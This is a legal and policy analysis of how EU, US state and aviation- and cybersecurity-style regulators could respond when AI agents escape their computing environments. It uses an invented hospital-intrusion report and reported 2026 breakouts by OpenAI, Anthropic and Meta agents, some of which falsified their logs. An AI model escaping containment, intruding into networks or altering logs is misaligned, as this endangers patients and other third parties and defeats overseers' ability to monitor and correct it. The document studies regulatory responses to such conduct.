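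Read literally, the AI Act would let the Commission order the hospital developer to withdraw its model sooner than it could order the developer to limit its agents' network access. The Commission probably wouldn't try this, because EU measures have to be proportionate and a court could annul a withdrawal order if a smaller step would have been enough.

Two injuries at one hospital might not amount to a systemic risk at Union level. The Commission would have a better case if the evaluation showed that the model often escaped from ordinary maintenance tasks, because customers across Europe would be running the same model. It could then request stricter isolation, better monitoring or a limit on what the agents could do without human approval.

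A withdrawal or recall might also leave the source of the danger in place. These measures concern the model's availability on the market, but the hospital agent was working for the developer's own engineers. The developer could comply by cutting off its European customers while its engineers kept running agents. The safeguards clause is better suited to this problem, although it takes longer to use. If a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall the copies.

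#### Emergency measures

The Commission's procedural regulation adds a faster route for urgent cases. The Commission may order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It must first find an apparent infringement based on an initial review of the evidence, but it doesn't have to open formal proceedings beforehand. If other hospitals were reporting similar intrusions, this would be the obvious power to use.

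The regulation's provision for interim measures may be open to legal challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act that allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither provision mentions interim measures. A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the EU's legislators never granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so in an emergency. No court appears to have ruled on this.

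#### Binding commitments

A developer may prefer to negotiate. If it offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The hospital developer might promise to keep maintenance agents off external networks and let outside experts check the controls. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, in which companies often settle without a formal finding that they broke the law.

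Accepting commitments from the developer could produce a fix much faster than a contested case, but it could also leave the public without an official account of what went wrong. The Commission can reopen the case if the commitments don't work, if the developer breaks them or if it gave misleading information. However, Article 101 doesn't expressly list a broken commitment as a ground for a fine, whereas the Digital Omnibus does so for AI systems.

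### Fines and the developer's defence

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on models, including by failing to report a serious incident. Withholding information, giving a misleading answer, denying access and ignoring a requested measure are separate grounds for a fine. The maximum for every ground is 3% of turnover or €15 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but that figure does not appear in the text of Article 101.

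For a developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover, 3% would be €600 million. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Commission couldn't fine the hospital developer simply because its agent had injured two people. It would have to find, for instance, that the developer had negligently failed to mitigate the risk or had sent its report too late.

The developer has several chances to defend itself. Article 94 gives it the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. It must also give the developer at least ten working days to respond before taking the measure, unless the matter is too urgent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations of up to 50 pages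 plus annexes.

At that stage the developer can also see the Commission's file. Outside lawyers and technical experts may read most of it unredacted, as long as they don't pass confidential material to the developer. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer could also ask the EU courts to annul a withdrawal, but it would have to make a separate request to suspend the withdrawal in the meantime.

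These safeguards take time, and the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a case. Its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, may be a guide. Christoph recounts that the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. He says several companies nevertheless began to take compliance more seriously.

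The Commission also lacks the power to impose daily penalties on a model developer until it answers or complies. It can do this for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, at up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payment" in passing but doesn't expressly authorise any for models. A very rich developer might prefer a single fine, perhaps years later, to handing over its logs.

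### What the office has done since August

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters, 31 July) reports that the Commission was already talking to both companies about their models' intrusions. The Commission couldn't compel either company to answer until enforcement began, on schedule, on 2 August. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems but didn't delay enforcement against model developers.

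The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital, a consultancy, reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

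The office called these documents a "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. Article 91 makes no such exception for models, so a developer would take a considerable risk by treating the request as optional.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, reports that the AI Office reviewed documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily, found them insufficient and sent information requests about the Hugging Face break-in and the intrusions that Anthropic had disclosed. Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the office's questions addressed security, external evaluation and how companies monitor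 the use of their models.

These requests may have been part of the August round or may have come later. Either way, the AI Office used its new power within about three months of OpenAI's announcement, apparently specifically because of an incident. California's attorney general served his subpoena on 30 September, so neither authority was obviously faster.

The Commission can request information without opening formal proceedings, even if the press calls the request an investigation. No evaluation, requested measure, binding commitment or fine involving a model developer appears to be public. Mätzler, writing on 2 December, still treated the requests as the start of active enforcement.

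The Commission could have trouble fining OpenAI for what it did in July. The duty to report serious incidents already applied then, but the Commission's power to fine model developers only began on 2 August, so OpenAI could argue that a penalty would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case over anything that continued after that date, such as a failure to correct inadequate safeguards, and over OpenAI's answers to its questions.

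### Does the Act cover models that developers haven't released?

According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. This difference in release status could determine how much of the incident the AI Office can investigate.

The case against the office's authority starts with the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts it into service, and Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before then. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, argues that these rules together leave a structural gap. A developer could run its most dangerous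 model for months without owing any of the duties that the AI Office enforces.

The Commission could reply that its 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so duties on systemic risk can apply before release if the model later reaches the market. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and they are less help with a model that the company never intends to release. The Commission could also cite a recital in the Act, which says that the exemption for purely internal use shouldn't apply if the use affects people's rights. That would help if patients were injured or agents took personal data. Recitals can guide a court's interpretation, but they can't override the Act's articles.

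Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but that may not be enough to make the incident such testing, because the Act defines it as a planned exercise outside the laboratory and OpenAI had meant the agents to stay inside.

The presence of GPT-5.6 Sol may be enough to bring this incident under the EU AI Act, because OpenAI can't easily rely on the exclusion for unreleased models if a released one took part in the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be, and notes that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. The next incident might involve only an unreleased model. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that other lawyers doubt the Act covers even the present cases.

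The hospital developer has no such argument about its model, because its report describes "one of our released models". If the engineers had been running an unreleased model, the developer could argue to the AI Office that Articles 91 to 93 didn't apply. California's SB 53 would still cover the incident, because its definition of a frontier model doesn't depend on release. California would then be entitled to a report but have little power to follow it up, and the EU might not be able to use its stronger powers.

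The developer might answer the questions anyway. It would need the AI Office's goodwill when it wanted to release the model, and a refusal could lead the office to look more closely at its other products. The dispute would become much more serious if the Commission demanded access to the unreleased model's weights.

### Developers outside the EU

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, but the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, and the Commission can send information requests to either the developer or the representative.

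If the hospital were in Ohio, the incident might still matter to the AI Office. Article 55 doesn't expressly limit serious incidents to those in Europe, and an agent that escaped in Ohio could escape in Belgium too. But the Commission would need to show a risk at Union level before it requested safeguards.

Enforcement is harder if a developer has no offices, bank accounts or other assets in Europe. American courts don't usually collect fines for foreign governments. The Commission's best leverage over such a company is access to the European market. A developer could leave that market to avoid future supervision, including information requests, but it would lose its European revenue, and the Commission could still fine it for earlier infringements.

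### Enough people to use the powers?

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary reply, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) described plans to add an enforcement team to the office.

The office's staff have a great deal to do. According to Huxiu, more than 30 companies received the first requests, and the staff have to read all the answers. The Digital Omnibus added supervision of many AI systems to the office's work. It also requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, but that requirement is subject to the ordinary budget process and doesn't specify a number of staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people by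 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

Wijk and colleagues showed at OpenAI that even a small team can learn a lot about one incident if it has good access. The AI Office could probably assemble a similar team for the hospital case. It would find it much harder to run several evaluations at once, which another summer like that of 2026 might require.

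## What can national authorities in the EU do?

National authorities in the EU have strong powers over AI products. They can demand documents, inspect offices without notice and order a company to withdraw or recall a product. But they could probably do little about the hospital incident. The duty to report incidents to them has no practical effect until December 2027 at the earliest, and the hospital agent probably isn't the kind of product it covers. The AI Office, rather than national authorities, also generally supervises products whose maker built the underlying model.

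### Models and the systems built on them

The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems. A model is trained software that can perform many kinds of task. A system is a working product whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*. In the hospital report, the system is the agent, which consists of the model, its instructions, its tools for running commands and its network connection.

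Either the model or the system built around it could have caused the accident. If the model tends to ignore limits, other products built on it may be dangerous too. If the engineers left a password where the agent could find it, the fault is in the system, and the same model might be harmless elsewhere.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the result as a hybrid in which the EU supervises models and national authorities enforce most of the rules on systems. If a Belgian software company had built the maintenance agent on the developer's model and sold it to hospitals, the AI Office could test the model, but a Belgian market surveillance authority would deal with the company.

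### Reporting under Article 73

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents to the market surveillance authority where the incident happened. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, normally gives them up to 15 days, but only ten if someone dies and two if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

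A hospital that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider about an incident immediately, which the Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). If the provider doesn't respond within 24 hours, the hospital itself must report the incident, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. After the Hugging Face break-in, the American attorneys general had to ask OpenAI by letter to preserve evidence.

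The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take "appropriate measures", while Cal OES and New York's DFS office have no deadline. But the European duty is limited, because Article 73 refers to Article 19 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which covers only products that present a serious risk. The authority must have such a product withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would remove the danger, or must prohibit its supply. If the authority decides that the risk isn't serious, Article 19 doesn't require it to act.

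The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the measures ordered within seven days may include recalls. Companies usually have ten working days to respond, so to order a recall that quickly, the authority would have to treat the case as urgent and hear the company afterwards. It might also have to rely on the incomplete first report alone.

National authorities must also notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, even if they take no action. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one aim of the reporting system. For example, two unexplained injuries in Belgium might not reveal a pattern on their own, but the Commission could recognize one if Spain reported similar injuries.

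Article 73 largely exempts medical devices. If the hospital's own AI dosing software had caused the wrong doses, and that software was a medical device, its maker would report the injuries under medical-device law. The maker would have to file a report under the AI Act only for a breach of fundamental rights. Taylor Wessing describes a similar exception for finance and critical infrastructure, where companies already have equivalent reporting duties.

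### Powers from product-safety law

The European Commission's *Article 74* page shows that Regulation 2019/1020 applies to every AI system the AI Act covers, much as it applies to toys or lifts. Each country must give its authorities the power to:

- demand documents, data and technical information, including access to embedded software
- enter business premises and inspect them without notice
- obtain a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it
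- open an investigation on their own initiative
- require a company to correct a breach or remove a risk
- restrict, withdraw or recall the product if the company doesn't act
- impose penalties

An authority doesn't need an incident report to use these powers, though a country may require court approval first. If the evidence is in another EU country, the authority can ask its counterpart there for help. For high-risk systems, it can also see the training and testing data. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

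The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out a procedure for dangerous AI systems. An authority that has sufficient reason to think a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the AI Act. If it doesn't, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, giving the company at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority must itself restrict the system on the national market.

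An authority can issue an order against a dangerous system under Article 79 only if it also finds a breach of the Act. Article 82 allows action against a dangerous system that complies with the Act, but only if the system is high-risk.

The regulation provides for public alerts in two ways. Under Article 16, an authority can order a company to alert the public when it recalls a product, or to warn users at risk. Under Article 17, the authority itself must publish any information it considers relevant to protecting end users, while respecting commercial secrets. It must do so even if it hasn't found a breach or a serious risk. Californians, by contrast, are entitled only to anonymised information about incidents once a year.

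### How an alert reaches other countries

Regulation 2019/1020 uses the EU's rapid-alert system for dangerous products. The system appears in the regulation as RAPEX, but it has been called Safety Gate since the General Product Safety Regulation took effect in December 2024.

An authority must send an alert when it acts, or plans to act, against a product that presents a serious risk and the problem extends beyond its own country. The alert identifies the product, its origin and its supplier, and describes the danger and what the authority has done. The Commission passes the alert on to the other countries, whose authorities can then look for the product in their own markets. An authority must also send an alert if a company reports that it has voluntarily dealt with a serious risk.

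This system works well for a toy with a batch number, but an AI agent may run on servers outside the EU and change every week. Other national authorities might therefore find it hard to tell whether companies in their countries were using the dangerous version.

A restriction that one country's authority imposes under Article 79 can extend to the rest of the EU, even if the risk isn't serious. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, and if nobody objects within three months, the EU treats the restriction as justified. Authorities in the other member states must then restrict the system too.

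### Which powers apply now

Articles 73, 74, 75 and 79 have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

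The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the original proposal, explains that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, so duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on that definition have no practical effect until then. The legislators later replaced the proposed timetable with fixed dates, but the same reasoning holds. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for the start of incident reporting.

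| Power or duty | What authorities can use it for today | What the high-risk rules will add |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Nothing | Reports from providers of high-risk systems |
| Document demands, inspections and orders (Regulation 2019/1020) | Mainly enforcing the AI Act's bans and transparency rules | Enforcing the safety requirements for high-risk systems |
| Access to training data and source code (Article 74) | Nothing | Checking high-risk systems |
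| Corrective orders (Article 79) | Banned systems, and dangerous systems that break the transparency rules | Dangerous high-risk systems that break the Act |
| Public information (Article 17 of the regulation) | AI systems covered by the Act | More evidence on which to base a warning |

Some products will stay outside the high-risk rules even after those dates. If a company puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once the company significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool that went on sale in November 2027 and never changed might never require an incident report. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

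Some countries were also slow to appoint anyone to use these powers. By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine of the 27 member states had designated both types of authority the Act requires, and six had designated none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026). In spring 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page listed contact points for eight countries. Belgium wasn't among them, although it may have named a contact point since.

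### When the same company makes the model and the system

Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, only the AI Office supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group made both. For example, if OpenAI sells an agent built on its own model, a national authority can't enforce the AI Act against OpenAI over that agent. The office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and some uses of AI in policing, border control, finance and the courts.

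This arrangement makes practical sense because investigators may not know after an accident whether the fault lies in the model or in the software around it, and one office can examine both. The Commission also expected it to save staff. In its 2025 presentation, it estimated that it would need the equivalent of 53 full-time employees for the work, compared with 117 across the national authorities.

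The disadvantage is that the authority closest to the victims may hear about the incident late. Providers of these high-risk systems will report to the AI Office, which must promptly send the relevant information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the representative is in Dublin and someone is injured in Belgium, Article 75 requires the office to inform the Irish authority but doesn't expressly require it to inform the Belgian one.

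The Belgian authority could ask the AI Office to act, but it would need solid reasons to suspect a breach and would have to send the request through Belgium's contact point. The office would then have up to four months to say whether it intended to use its powers.

National authorities still supervise most organisations that use these systems. If a Belgian hospital bought the developer's agent and ran it carelessly, the national authority could examine the hospital's conduct while the AI Office examined the developer's.

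### Does the hospital agent fall outside Article 73?

If the hospital in the invented report is in Belgium, the developer does not have to file an Article 73 report in February 2027, because no system counts as high-risk yet. The same incident in 2029 would probably not require one either. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, and the developer's engineers were using this agent for maintenance. The Act's high-risk list includes some hospital uses, such as emergency triage, and safety components of some critical infrastructure, but not general computer maintenance. The agent also does not count as a medical device just because it broke into a medication system.

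An authority might argue that a general agent is high-risk if customers can use it for a listed purpose. Article 75 provides for this possibility and requires national authorities to work with the AI Office when they suspect that such a system breaks the rules. The argument is much stronger for an agent a hospital uses for triage than for one its developer uses for maintenance.

The developer would still have to report to the AI Office under Article 55 if its model carries systemic risk. The Act also requires it to inform national authorities "as appropriate", so the Belgian authority might receive a copy.

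Article 79 offers little more help. Its text refers to AI systems without qualification, but a recital (Springlex, 2024) limits the procedure to high-risk systems, banned systems and systems that break the transparency rules. A maintenance agent would probably be none of these. Even on a broader reading, the authority would have to identify a requirement that the agent had breached, and the Act imposes few on ordinary systems.

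An authority could try to rely on Regulation 2019/1020 directly. Article 16 requires authorities to act against a product that is liable to compromise the health or safety of users, even if it complies with the law. The developer could reply that the injured patients weren't users of the agent, and that Article 79 of the AI Act is the more specific rule. It could also argue that an agent its engineers ran only for themselves, perhaps in California, was never on the EU market. These are good arguments, and the authority would have little reason to test them, because Article 75 of the AI Act assigns supervision of the developer's own agent to the AI Office.

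### Who could warn the public?

Under the AI Act, the AI Office is the authority most likely to have the power to issue a warning. The Digital Omnibus applies Article 17 of the market surveillance regulation to the office's work on AI systems. If the developer also offered the agent to customers in the EU, the office could tell them that the agent had escaped during maintenance and advise them to keep it off outside networks. The office wouldn't need to show that the agent was high-risk.

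Article 17 protects end users, which the regulation defines as people or organisations in the EU that have been supplied with the product. The agent's customers qualify, but other hospitals that the agent might break into don't. A warning to customers could protect those hospitals indirectly. If the developer had never supplied the agent in the EU or put it into service there, Article 17 probably wouldn't apply. The AI Office could still use its powers over the model, but the main articles on models contain no similar duty to inform the public.

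A national cybersecurity authority might be able to warn people sooner, using an older law. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general law on network security, most hospitals must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. After consulting the hospital, the authority can then inform the public if this is necessary to prevent or deal with an incident. Belgium's authority, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, could describe how the intruder got in and what other hospitals should check, but only the developer would know why the agent had left its assigned environment.

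## Can a regulator warn or instruct the whole industry?

None of the frontier AI laws clearly lets an authority order every developer to look for a fault that one of them has reported. A few authorities can issue a non-binding advisory, and the EU's AI Office can put the same questions to every company it supervises. American regulators of aviation and cybersecurity have much more direct tools, and their recent experience shows how those tools can fail.

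### How an airworthiness directive works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, can turn a problem with one aircraft into a binding rule for every aircraft of the same design. Such a rule is an airworthiness directive. According to the eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the government's online copy of the regulation, the FAA issues one when it finds that:

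1. an unsafe condition exists in an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance, and
2. other products with the same type design probably have that condition too, or will probably develop it.

Neither finding requires a crash or a violation. An internal panel called the Corrective Action Review Board first evaluates the suspected danger, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* page. The agency then typically publishes a proposed rule and takes comments before making it final. In an emergency, it can skip the proposal and comments and send the directive straight to the operators.

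A directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on how crews fly the aircraft. It binds whoever operates the aircraft, and each flight that doesn't comply with it is a separate violation. It still applies if an airline has modified the part in question. The airline can propose a different solution that is acceptably safe, but can't use it until an FAA manager approves it.

Manufacturers often work out the repair and describe it in a service document, which the FAA can make compulsory by including it in a directive. If the two conflict, the directive prevails. An AI regulator would probably need a similar division of labour, since the developer's engineers would usually understand the fault long before officials did.

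### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Crews had reported problems with the aircraft on each of the three previous days, according to a briefing memo for a U.S. House of Representatives (2019) hearing. The crew on 28 October had much the same trouble as the crew that crashed. They switched off the autopilot, manually adjusted the trim (the setting of the tail surface that helps hold the nose up or down) and landed safely in Jakarta. Mechanics then serviced and tested the aircraft and decided it was ready to fly.

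The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. It had found that a false reading from a single sensor could make the aircraft repeatedly push its nose down. Airlines had three days to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots how to recognise this, cut power to the trim motors and trim by hand. The safe landing on 28 October suggested that this procedure could work.

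But the FAA's directive didn't mention MCAS, the software that was moving the tail, or require Boeing to change it. It relied on pilots to work out what was happening within seconds, while several alarms were going off. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the aircraft (2020), one of Boeing's test pilots had taken about ten seconds to react to an MCAS fault in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

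A second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board the Ethiopian Airlines flight. In their preliminary report, Ethiopian investigators found that the pilots had cut power to the trim motors, as the directive prescribed, but couldn't trim the aircraft by hand. The pilots appear to have then restored the power, and the software pushed the nose down again.

On 11 March the FAA (2019) told other countries' regulators that it would act if the data showed a need. But more than 40 countries, including every EU member state, had grounded the aircraft before the United States did, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. The FAA grounded it on 13 March.

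The FAA grounded the 737 MAX through its *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) rather than an airworthiness directive. The order relied on a separate statute that lets the agency issue immediate orders in an emergency. This mattered because the FAA still hadn't established what caused the second crash. New evidence from the wreckage and better satellite tracking data pointed only to "the possibility of a shared cause", according to the order, as quoted in Air Transport World's *FAA grounds MAXs, cites new data and physical evidence*.

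The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months, and replaced it with an airworthiness directive that required corrective action on existing American aircraft before they flew again. Airlines also had to retrain their pilots and carry out maintenance, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*.

A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety" after the first crash (Kaji, Maile and Stoddart, 2020, *Lawmakers fault Boeing, FAA following 737 Max investigation*). The FAA was right not to wait for a full diagnosis before telling pilots anything. Its mistake was to rely on a provisional remedy instead of a repair for four months, even after its own analysis had predicted more crashes. The same partial diagnosis could have justified a temporary grounding, which, unlike a remedy, doesn't depend on knowing exactly what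 is wrong.

### Directives and alerts in cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, also issues emergency directives, but they bind only federal civilian agencies. Banks, hospitals, AI developers, state governments, the military and the intelligence agencies don't have to follow them. The law lets CISA issue an emergency directive as soon as officials reasonably suspect a substantial threat to an agency's information security.

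On 25 September 2025, CISA issued Emergency Directive 25-03 after attackers began exploiting flaws in firewalls made by Cisco. The government had hundreds of the devices, and a CISA official called the threat "widespread" (Claims Journal (2025) carried the remark). An intruder could take full control of a firewall, turn off its protections and move into the network behind it. CISA's *ED 25-03* gave agencies a series of deadlines:

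- By 26 September, they had to examine firewalls that faced the internet for signs of intrusion, send CISA copies of the devices' memory and install Cisco's updates.
- By 30 September, they had to disconnect devices that Cisco was about to stop supporting.
- By 2 October, they had to send CISA an inventory of the devices and a record of what they had done.

The directive therefore required agencies to check their devices, fix them and report back. The reports turned out to be essential, because agencies had marked some devices as "patched" when the software version they had installed was still vulnerable, and attackers were exploiting such versions inside federal agencies (Help Net Security's *“Patched” but still exposed*). In November, CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) listed the minimum safe versions and recommended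 extra precautions for devices that agencies had updated after 26 September. CISA didn't give the share of agencies or devices that had complied, so outsiders know only that some of the reported compliance was false.

A February 2026 directive on another Cisco product set even shorter deadlines. CISA issued it on a Wednesday and gave agencies until the next night to list their affected systems and until 5 p.m. on Friday to install the updates, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026).

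CISA keeps a public list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, of flaws that attackers are already using. A standing order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, requires federal civilian agencies to fix flaws according to how dangerous they are. Agencies have three days to fix the worst and must comply fully with the order by 7 December 2026, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Other organisations hear about the same flaws through alerts, but they don't have to act on them. When CISA (2026) announced the order in June, it offered the same approach to any organisation as a practical tool. It warned that attackers may use AI to exploit a flaw soon after the fix comes out, which is a reason for every organisation to act quickly. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until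 Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had two days left to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on, while the rest of the world was making the same repairs without an order.

CISA has less legal power over agencies than the FAA has over airlines. SecurityWeek pointed out that the order that 26-04 built on required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalise those that missed the deadlines. Still, agencies seem to do the work eventually. In January 2026 CISA retired ten old emergency directives because agencies had carried out the required actions or because a standing order now covered them (Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews*).

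The directives also reach some private companies indirectly. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices* passed the firewall directive on to water utilities as a strong recommendation. Cloud companies that sell to the government felt more pressure, because those that want to keep their federal customers have a strong reason to respond. On the evening of the February directive, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, emailed all the providers in its marketplace to say that the emergency was real and "action is required" (FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026)).

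### Why one developer's incident can matter to the others

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic found its three intrusions only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to search its old test logs.

The best argument for an industry-wide notice is that it could prompt other developers to check their own systems. OpenAI's announcement served as an unofficial notice without a regulator's involvement, but it came about two months after an OpenAI team first noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. If other developers had heard about that in late May, they could have searched their logs and tightened their tests before the July attack, though some might have found nothing or not bothered to look.

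A notice might also have helped to identify whose agents were responsible, which Hugging Face didn't know when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An authority able to contact every frontier developer could have sent them the technical traces that day and asked each one to look for a match. OpenAI made the connection itself on 20 July, so a notice would have saved four days at most. It could have saved much more time if the developer responsible had had weaker monitoring.

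### What an AI notice would need

An airworthiness directive depends on a shared design. Models from different developers don't share one, because each company trains its own and keeps the details secret. A rule limited to "the same type design" would therefore rarely extend beyond the developer that filed the report. Part 39 also covers engines and appliances, which are a better comparison because they can be identical in aircraft from different manufacturers. AI developers may likewise run different models in the same isolation software, give agents the same kinds of tools or copy the same training method. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability. If other companies used that software, a conventional security alert would have been enough to warn them.

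The three companies' incidents, however, don't seem to have come from one software bug. At all three companies, agents in tests could reach outside systems that they had no permission to enter. A notice about that would have to describe a practice, such as running hacking tests on machines with any route to the internet, which is harder to define than a software version.

Each developer would also need a check it could run. Searching logs for unexpected outside connections is a good one, because it doesn't require understanding why the agents behaved as they did. It works only if the company kept its logs and the agents didn't alter them. Some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their logs, so a developer might have to compare the agents' logs with separate network records.

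The fix is the hardest part. Engineers can close a route to the internet in an afternoon, but no update reliably removes a model's tendency to look for another one. Suppose an authority with the necessary power had received the hospital report in February 2027 and still didn't know how the agent had escaped. It could send something like this:

> To all frontier developers: On 9 February an AI agent doing maintenance work left its assigned computing environment and entered a hospital's network. We do not yet know why. Within three days, search your network records since 1 December for outside connections by your maintenance agents. Until you finish, let these agents connect to outside networks only when an engineer has approved the connection. Within seven days, tell us what you searched, what you found and what you could not check.

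This invented notice contains a check, a temporary limit and a duty to report back, but no permanent remedy. After the 737 MAX, it would be sensible to take these steps first and add a remedy once the authority had evidence about the cause. The authority would need to say plainly that engineers who had finished the check had not solved the problem.

The regulator would also have to decide whom to address. An airworthiness directive binds aircraft operators, but a notice to frontier developers would miss the hospitals, software firms and others that run agents built on a developer's model. If the model's weights are public, the developer may not know who those operators are. Potential victims need a different message, since a hospital wants to know how the intruder got in and can do nothing about the agent's training.

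The last requirement is a legal basis. A non-binding notice needs little more than permission to publish the information. To make the example binding, an authority would need a statute that lets it give orders to companies it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing.

### What the frontier AI laws allow

No state law provides that basis for the whole notice. In California, Cal OES's cybersecurity unit could probably send the hospital notice under its older duty to warn of cyberattacks, with the deadlines changed to recommendations. The state would have no obvious equivalent authority to warn about a breakout that involved no intrusion.

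New York comes closest to a directive. The DFS office can't order developers to block their agents, but under its rulemaking power it could try to require all of them to report whether they had found similar incidents. An ordinary rule takes months, but the State Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies adopt an emergency rule at once, for up to 90 days, if public health, safety or general welfare requires it. The office could therefore try to justify the last sentence of the invented notice as an emergency reporting requirement. Developers would have to search their records to answer, so the rule would achieve most of what a mandatory check would. A court might find that the rule exceeded the office's power.

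Illinois has neither the rulemaking power nor an express power to warn. Its attorney general could publish a consumer alert or write to companies, as attorneys general often do, but couldn't make the letter binding.

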